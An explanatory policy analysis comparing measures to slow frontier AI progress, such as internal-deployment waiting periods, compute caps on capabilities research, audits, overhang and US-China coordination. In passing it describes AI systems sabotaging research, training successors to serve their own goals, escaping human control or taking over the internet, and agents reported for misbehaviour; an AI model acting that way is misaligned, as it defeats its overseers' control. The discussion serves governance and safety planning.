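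Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They projected that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because research continues with the best AI model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

Waiting periods gain more time as AI does more of the research. Suppose a new model would make research 1% faster. A company that has to wait *w* days to use it loses 1% of *w* days of progress. Adding up many small improvements gives

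delay ≈ w × ln R,

where R is how many times faster better AI makes research between the start of the policy and the threshold. If AI doesn't speed up research at all, R is 1 and the wait gains nothing. If better AI makes research 2.7 times faster, the delay is about one waiting period, and if it makes research 7.4 times faster, the delay is about two. Lifland's figures for the 14-day wait fit this pattern. They are what one would expect if better AI makes research about 2.7 times faster by the time it is fully automated, and about 7.4 times faster by the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

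The formula is an approximation for short waits. Longer waits add slightly less delay per day of waiting, because slower research produces less new progress to hold back. This may be why Gould and Bostock found a delay of 2.6 times the length of the wait for a 14-day wait, but only 2.1 times for a 60-day wait.

So far, a waiting period would have gained very little time. If METR is right about how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research, R is about 1.7, and a 14-day waiting period in force throughout that acceleration would have delayed Anthropic by about a week. Tadepalli argues that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, because Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase its research compute as its researchers became more productive. If so, R is at most about 1.4, and the same waiting period would have delayed Anthropic by at most about five days.

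*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) estimates the delay from the 14-day wait more simply. If six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, the six waits add up to 84 days. Häggström treats every wait as a complete pause to be generous to Anthropic, and still considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock's estimate, which allows for research during the wait, is 37 days, less than half as long.

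### Which models have to wait

The projections for the 60- to 90-day wait assume it applies to every small improvement in a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a rule that would make this harder. It compares each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so small improvements add up until they trigger a new one. The company would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the exact weights, and could use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The minimum wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Companies could keep training a model while it waited, partly because stopping would create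 an overhang of better algorithms that they had not yet used.

In August the AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer wait. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed letting companies use a model for AI research only once perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. This would slow progress and also postpone the point at which AI could sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own goals.

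A freeze goes further by permanently banning the use of models above a chosen capability level in AI research. A freeze at today's level would stop better AI from speeding up research further. In the earlier example of ever shorter doublings, this gains 14 months if AI alone causes the acceleration.

### Capping the compute for capabilities research

Dean and Larsen propose limiting the share of compute that a company can use to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by a year. They published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

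The cap restricts experiments, training and the AI agents that do research, so it reduces AI labor as well as research compute. Their example of a reallocation goes down to 20%, not 15%:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
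| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research and the customer traffic used for training both count towards the cap. Together they fall from 66% to 20%.

Cutting research from 66% to 15% of the company's compute would be a level cut with k equal to 4.4. If the company's total compute quadruples each year, its research compute returns to its old level after about 13 months. This is close to the projected delay of a year, although the projection must also account for AI's growing contribution to research.

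To delay the explosion by a year, the cap must halve the average speed of progress if the explosion would otherwise begin a year after the cap starts, or cut it to a third if the explosion would begin after only six months. Cutting research compute 4.4-fold roughly halves the speed of software progress under Tadepalli's equation, even if labor stays the same. Having fewer AI agents would slow progress further, so a delay of around a year is plausible.

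The August proposal would have been stricter. It required companies, for example, to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would also have had to publish nearly all the code and results of their safety research. Auditors would not have had to judge whether a project was really about safety, and companies would have had less reason to use safety research to develop secret capabilities.

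Moving compute to safety research delays AI only if the compute comes from capabilities research rather than from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources in an economic model. If the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, safety research that takes compute only from customers reduces it to 51% in the model. The best policy Gan tested that also cut capabilities research was at most one percentage point better. These numbers depend heavily on how much extra safety research achieves, but they show that a measure can reduce risk without gaining any time.

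### Checking that a company keeps to the cap

A cap does little if companies can hide what their chips are doing. Dean and Larsen want each company to log every job on its chips, including who ran it, how long it took and, where relevant, which model and data it used. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had not counted as capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the results.

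A company determined to cheat could get around these basic checks, for example by renting chips elsewhere or labeling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% could really be using 21%. With compute quadrupling every year, the company would return to its old level of research compute after about 10 months instead of 13.

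Waiting periods need much the same verification. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could secretly use a new model for research on unmonitored chips. An auditor who watched only the main data centers would miss this research.

### Which measure works when

Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (elifland and romeo, 2026) wrote *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* in response to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who prefers restricting the internal use of new models to moving compute away from research. They think capping research compute is about as good as requiring a waiting period before new models are used internally, or slightly better, but say they could easily change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two measures. If one is much easier to get adopted, they would push for that one.

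A compute cap works immediately because research already depends on compute. A waiting period has little effect until AI contributes much more to research, but it becomes especially useful once AI research is fully automated. With a 90-day wait, no model can help build its successor until 90 days after its training ends, however quickly AI could otherwise do the work. A cap sets no such minimum. If it halves the speed of progress, it doubles the time left before the threshold, which gains a year when the threshold is a year away but only a month when it is a month away.

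The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a bill introduced in the California legislature in December 2026, includes both measures. It would apply from 1 April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research, but it doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the bill could gain a year or so if things go very well. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

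They also worry that the cap may come too late. One of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the median date for full automation of AI research in May 2027, and the others put it later that year. If the threshold is a month away when the cap starts, slowing progress to a third of its normal speed would gain only two months. Independent checks of how companies use their compute would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts.

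The bill's exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 operations is another weakness. Lifland and colleagues think a newly trained model below that limit could already be better for research than older, larger models that had completed a wait of several months. That would require faster algorithmic progress than most estimates suggest. If algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year, six months of progress makes up for only a 1.7- to 2.4-fold difference in compute. A model trained at the limit would need 15 to 25 months of progress to match one trained with 10^26 operations. The exemption would therefore weaken the bill less at first than they fear, unless algorithms are now improving much faster, but it would matter more each year.

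The projected delays refer to different thresholds:

| Measure | What it restricts | Projected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Training compute for one model | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI's help with research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work and 37 days for superintelligence |
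| 60 to 90 day wait for every new model | AI's help with research | About 2 months for full automation of AI research and 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work; 126 days for superintelligence with a 60-day wait |
| 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 | Compute for experiments, training and AI researchers | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

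## Catch-up, rivals and whether a modest delay is enough

Most of these projections assume that a measure stays in force until AI reaches the threshold. If the measure ends sooner, developers may quickly make up some of the progress they missed, which would shorten the delay. Rivals who never slowed down can shorten it further.

### Why a delay can shrink afterwards

Overhang is progress that a restriction holds back and that developers could make quickly once it ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the limit and developers can then catch up with where they would have been without it.

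A one-year pause delays the threshold by a year if progress then resumes at its old rate, but gains nothing if developers catch up all the way to the old curve. AI Impacts expects the actual delay to be somewhere in between.

Companies can stockpile chips more easily than experience. Suppose a company stops developing more capable models for a year but keeps buying chips. In the example of five doublings of four months each, it misses three doublings. If half of the trend's growth comes from extra chips and half from what researchers learn by building models, the company ends the pause with enough chips for one and a half of the missing doublings. If it takes a year to bring those chips into use, it completes 4.5 doublings in that year instead of three:

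| Month | Doublings without a pause | Pause, then the old rate | Pause, then partial catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 (threshold) | 2 | 3 |
| 24 | – | 3 | 4.5 |
| 26 | – | 3.5 | 5 (threshold) |
| 32 | – | 5 (threshold) | – |

The one-year delay shrinks to six months. It would shrink less if the threshold were nearer, because the trend would cross it before the company had finished catching up. With only two doublings to go, the pause would delay the crossing by about nine months.

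Nobody knows whether half is the right share. AI Impacts asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the algorithms of 2018 needed about 240 times as much compute as those of 2023 to get the same result, far more than chips alone would have provided.

But ideas can also accumulate if researchers keep working on new methods while they can't do large training runs. This may have happened at OpenAI. If gw's explanation of the company's sudden progress in pretraining is right, two years of research and spare compute took effect almost at once. AI Impacts doubts that there is any good historical precedent for overhang. The OpenAI case may be the closest, but it involves only one company and the explanation is unconfirmed.

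Developers are unlikely to catch up fully after a pause. They learn from each training run, so a run of 10^28 operations should go better if they did one of 10^27 a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investors, talented researchers and useful data, and they help with research. A pause interrupts all of this. In the example, a company with no new models to sell might not have been able to afford all those chips.

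### How a restriction ends

A limit on training compute might expire on a fixed date. A court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a breakthrough by a rival country. Companies might also evade it by training models in secret or moving abroad. Unless one of these things happens, the overhang of accumulated chips does no harm, however large it is.

AI Impacts recommends deciding in advance what follows a limit, such as safety tests for large training runs or a ceiling that rises gradually. Suppose the company in the example had to phase in its extra chips over three years instead of one. It would complete 3.5 doublings a year after the pause and reach the threshold in month 29, so nine months of the delay would remain. Progress after the pause would also be slower, with each doubling taking 3.4 months instead of 2.7.

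The overhang also depends on the kind of restriction. Making chips more expensive leaves companies with fewer of them, so it creates little overhang. The compute cap proposed by Dean and Larsen moves chips to other uses, and a company could move them back. If it raised research from 15% of its compute to the old share of 66% as soon as the cap ended, its research compute would rise 4.4-fold. But it would have to turn customers away, and it still wouldn't have the results of the experiments it had skipped.

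Spare chips can also run more copies of a finished model, which a limit on training alone would not prevent. A commenter on AI Impacts' essay guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and that eight are enough to run it. If so, the chips used for training could run more than a thousand copies.

### Slowing steadily or pausing

AI Impacts compares two years of steady progress with two years of no progress followed by a sudden jump to the same level. AI reaches that level on the same date either way, but with steady progress, researchers and governments get to know the models in between.

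Those models may be the most useful ones to study. Researchers can learn little about deception from an AI that can't deceive anyone, and if an AI can already escape human control, they may have no time to use what they learn. A month of safety work may achieve the most in a critical range between these two points. If so, a slowdown should make progress through that range as slow as possible and use little of the delay before AI reaches it.

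Amodei makes a similar argument about the 2023 calls for a pause. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are an almost endless source of insight. AI Impacts also considers time more valuable near the end, partly because people will know more clearly by then what dangerous AI looks like.

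The next table compares four ways to delay reaching the threshold by twelve months, from month 20 to month 32, in the example with no catch-up.

| Measure | Months spent on the last three doublings | Months spent on the last doubling | Delay if the threshold is half as high as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12 | 4 | – |
| Pause of 12 months today | 12 | 4 | 12 months |
| Half speed for 24 months from today | 16 | 4 | 12 months |
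| Half speed for the last three doublings | 24 | 8 | 8 months |
| Pause of 12 months before the last doubling | 24 | 16 | None |

With an immediate pause, researchers spend the whole extra year working with today's models. A pause just before the last doubling gives them by far the most time with models close to the threshold, but it is risky. If the threshold is one doubling lower than people think, AI reaches it just as the pause is due to begin.

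The main objection to slowing down only in the critical range is that nobody can identify the range in advance. Current tests already struggle to measure the longest tasks that AI can do. Lifland thinks judgments about whether to block a model will unavoidably be contested, because people can't assess the risks well. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, doubts that politicians will trust AI companies to slow down "at just the right time".

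The objection is strong against a late pause but much weaker against an early slowdown. Halving the speed from today gains the full year even if the threshold is lower than expected, though researchers then spend more of that year on weaker models. Governments could also adjust the speed as they learn more. For example, Lifland and colleagues want the US government to measure the capabilities of leading models regularly and use the results to change how much compute companies must devote to customers and safety. A tax on research compute that rises with use could be adjusted in the same way.

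The critical range also depends on the danger. Mass unemployment would depend on how widely businesses use AI, so slowing research would do little about models already on sale.

Leicht also argues that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. Few chips are idle now and democracies control most of the supply chain, and a long pause could change both. But governments could use a pause to improve their position, for example by protecting AI companies against theft.

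### Rivals who keep going

When the leading developer slows down, the world reaches the threshold later by the developer's own delay or by its lead over the nearest rival that keeps its speed, whichever is shorter. If a company is three months ahead and pauses for a year, the rival reaches the threshold three months after the company would have, so the world gains three months.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this kind of slowdown "burning a lead". A company can also drop out of the race and publish safety research for others to use, but the companies that stay in will still create the danger it wanted to avoid.

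*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American company could therefore gain a few months at most by slowing down alone, and all of them together could gain 6 to 12. Only the top of that range reaches the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. Gaining more would require Chinese companies to slow down as well.

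They might do so without any agreement, because they learn a lot from American models. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. *America First* predicts that pacing in the United States would also slow openly available models from the rest of the world. Anthropic thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

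How much delay the leader gets by slowing down depends on how much of a rival's progress comes from copying the leader. Suppose the leader is 20 months from the threshold and the rival is nine months behind. If the leader halves its speed and the rival doesn't slow down, the threshold is reached nine months later. If half of the rival's progress comes from copying and slows along with the leader, the rival loses a quarter of its speed and needs about 39 months instead of 29. The delay is then about 19 months, compared with 20 if there were no rival.

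### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack (2026), who writes for Forethought, argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that it can. In Parrack's view, the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable.

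If that is right, the American company could work at just over half speed without the Chinese company gaining on it. This would delay a threshold 20 months away by about 18 months. The delay could be considerably longer than the present lead because the rival would not be catching up in the meantime.

The figure of 1.9 is uncertain, though. If American companies do research almost twice as fast, their lead should be growing, yet by Amodei's estimate it still rarely exceeds a year. Chinese companies may be making up the difference by copying. The advantage may also be smaller than Parrack thinks, or too new to have had much effect, since AI has only recently begun to do much of the research.

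Parrack accepts that the lead is largely illusory if China can copy models or steal their weights, and sees this as another reason to slow down. American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile government, and pacing would give them time to improve their security.

Compute has uses besides research. Suppose China has one unit and spends half of it on research, while the United States has nine. If the United States matched that half unit, it would have 8.5 units left for running AI in its economy and armed forces, compared with China's half unit. Parrack's estimate of a 17-fold advantage in using AI comes from this comparison. The advantage would be a little smaller if several American companies each matched the Chinese research effort.

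Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow progress. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. A company that loses two months a year to such setbacks makes about as much progress as one that works 17% more slowly without any. The two would therefore reach dangerous capabilities at the same time, so pacing of this kind could prevent accidents but wouldn't gain any time.

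The first of Parrack's three objections to the argument about compute is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. The estimate that American research would be 1.9 times as fast is roughly the square root of the leading American company's 3.5-fold advantage in compute. If the leading Chinese company had a third of its country's AI compute, pooling would triple what it could use and cut that advantage to 1.2-fold. By the same rule, American research would then be only about 8% faster. The United States would still have nine times as much compute as China nationwide, but it would have to pool its compute too to use that advantage for research.

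The second objection is that export controls on chips might fail. Anthropic describes a scenario for 2028 in which loopholes stay open and Chinese companies catch up or pull ahead with the help of American compute. Pacing would make such a failure more harmful, because American companies would have used up some of their lead. The third objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. A country that deliberately keeps only a small lead has to measure it well, and outsiders can't easily see what a Chinese company has developed but not released.

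Catching up after a pause would reduce both the delay and the lead lost by a leader that slows down alone. If the leader could quickly return to its old curve, it would lose little of its lead but reach the threshold only slightly later than without the pause. If it could only resume its old rate of growth, both the delay and the damage to its lead would last.

### Slowing down together

An agreement between the United States and China would remove this problem, if each could trust the other to keep it. Carlsmith argues that whether a country does better by racing can depend on what its rival does, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma to which people often compare the race. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Racing then lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if your rival races, but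 raises it from 10% to 50% if your rival goes slowly.

Each country would then want to go slowly as long as the other did. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and its outcome depends largely on what each side expects of the other. A government that is sure its rival will race may start a race that neither wanted. The example no longer applies if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because it will race whatever the other does.

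Both sides would also have to accept the terms. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development unless China agrees to a mutual slowdown. Parrack's plan is to slow down while keeping a lead, so China may not agree to a pace that the United States could accept.

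### How much delay is enough?

Six weeks is a long time in a race between companies a few months apart, but it is short compared with the time that safety work might need. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, and that stopping or pausing its development is neither feasible nor desirable. He still wants to slow development now, at what he considers its most dangerous stage.

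In September Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the whole internet. Gaining even one extra year before a threshold that close would require at least halving the speed of progress. Anthropic's six-week training delay is projected to gain only days. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another points out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

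The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland writes that the group wants companies to pause capabilities research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

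Axios' *First look* describes the group's longer plan to delay superintelligence to 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and publish everything except their models' weights. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive at the end of 2028, progress from now until 2040 would have to average less than a sixth of its normal speed.

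The group still supports smaller measures, because they could give governments time to agree on larger ones. Dean and Larsen think the year gained by a 15% cap on capabilities research would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to spend that year setting up a lasting system.

These positions differ mainly over how much work safety needs and whether that work slows down along with capabilities. Suppose AI is 20 months from a dangerous threshold, and measure the remaining safety work by how many months it would take at today's pace. Some of that work may depend on better models, which researchers use as assistants and as subjects to study. That part slows down when capabilities do:

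| Safety work needed | Share that depends on better models | Delay needed | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | None | 10 months | 67% of normal |
| 30 months | Half | 20 months | 50% |
| 120 months | None | 8 years | 17% |
| 120 months | Half | 17 years | 9% |
| More than 20 months | All | No delay is enough | – |

The first two rows are close to Amodei's hope of an extra year or two, and the next two are closer to the AI Futures Project's view. If all safety work depended on better models, a slowdown would achieve nothing, because researchers would have done the same amount of work by the time AI reached the threshold.

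The last row is too pessimistic, because researchers can still learn a lot from existing models, and improving security against theft doesn't require better AI. A policy can also speed up safety research while slowing capabilities. For example, Lifland and colleagues propose requiring that a minimum share of compute go to safety. If such a rule made safety work one and a half times as fast, researchers could finish 30 months of work in 20, even if capabilities weren't delayed. But extra compute may not speed up safety research that much, since good ideas and good researchers may be scarcer.

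The amount of work remaining is much harder to judge. AI companies hope that AI will do most of the safety research. Carlsmith considers this important because human researchers are too few and too slow, but adds that AIs will need time to do the research too. Lifland doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI's help. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that excellent operations and moderate caution are enough, which he says Amodei has to assume. These are all educated guesses, because nobody has measured the remaining work.

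The two sides also want different degrees of safety from different kinds of AI. Amodei claims an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk before models reach critical capabilities. The AI Futures Project wants high confidence in safety before anyone builds superintelligence. An extra year could be very valuable by Amodei's standard and still fall far short of the AI Futures Project's.

### Costs and practical doubts

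Every month of delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A slowdown that delays those cures by a year could lead to many deaths. The harm would be smaller if companies moved compute to serving customers, because doctors and scientists could then use existing models more.

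Carlsmith also says that enforcing an international slowdown could concentrate power in a few governments or AI projects, that slowing down unwisely could give ground to authoritarian states, and that a badly designed policy could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He still thinks even a limited or temporary slowdown could help a great deal, and he wants governments to be able to slow AI down if they need to.

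Leicht's doubts are mostly practical. Nobody knows what pacing would mean in detail, and most ways of doing it are almost unworkable today. Compute limits, for example, are easy to measure but also fairly easy to game.

Public opinion is less of an obstacle. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slow. Leicht expects governments to try pacing soon, and fears that without preparation they will turn to blunt measures such as shutting down a company or two. He would rather have three kinds of rule ready to use in sequence: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards companies must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress they can make at a time.
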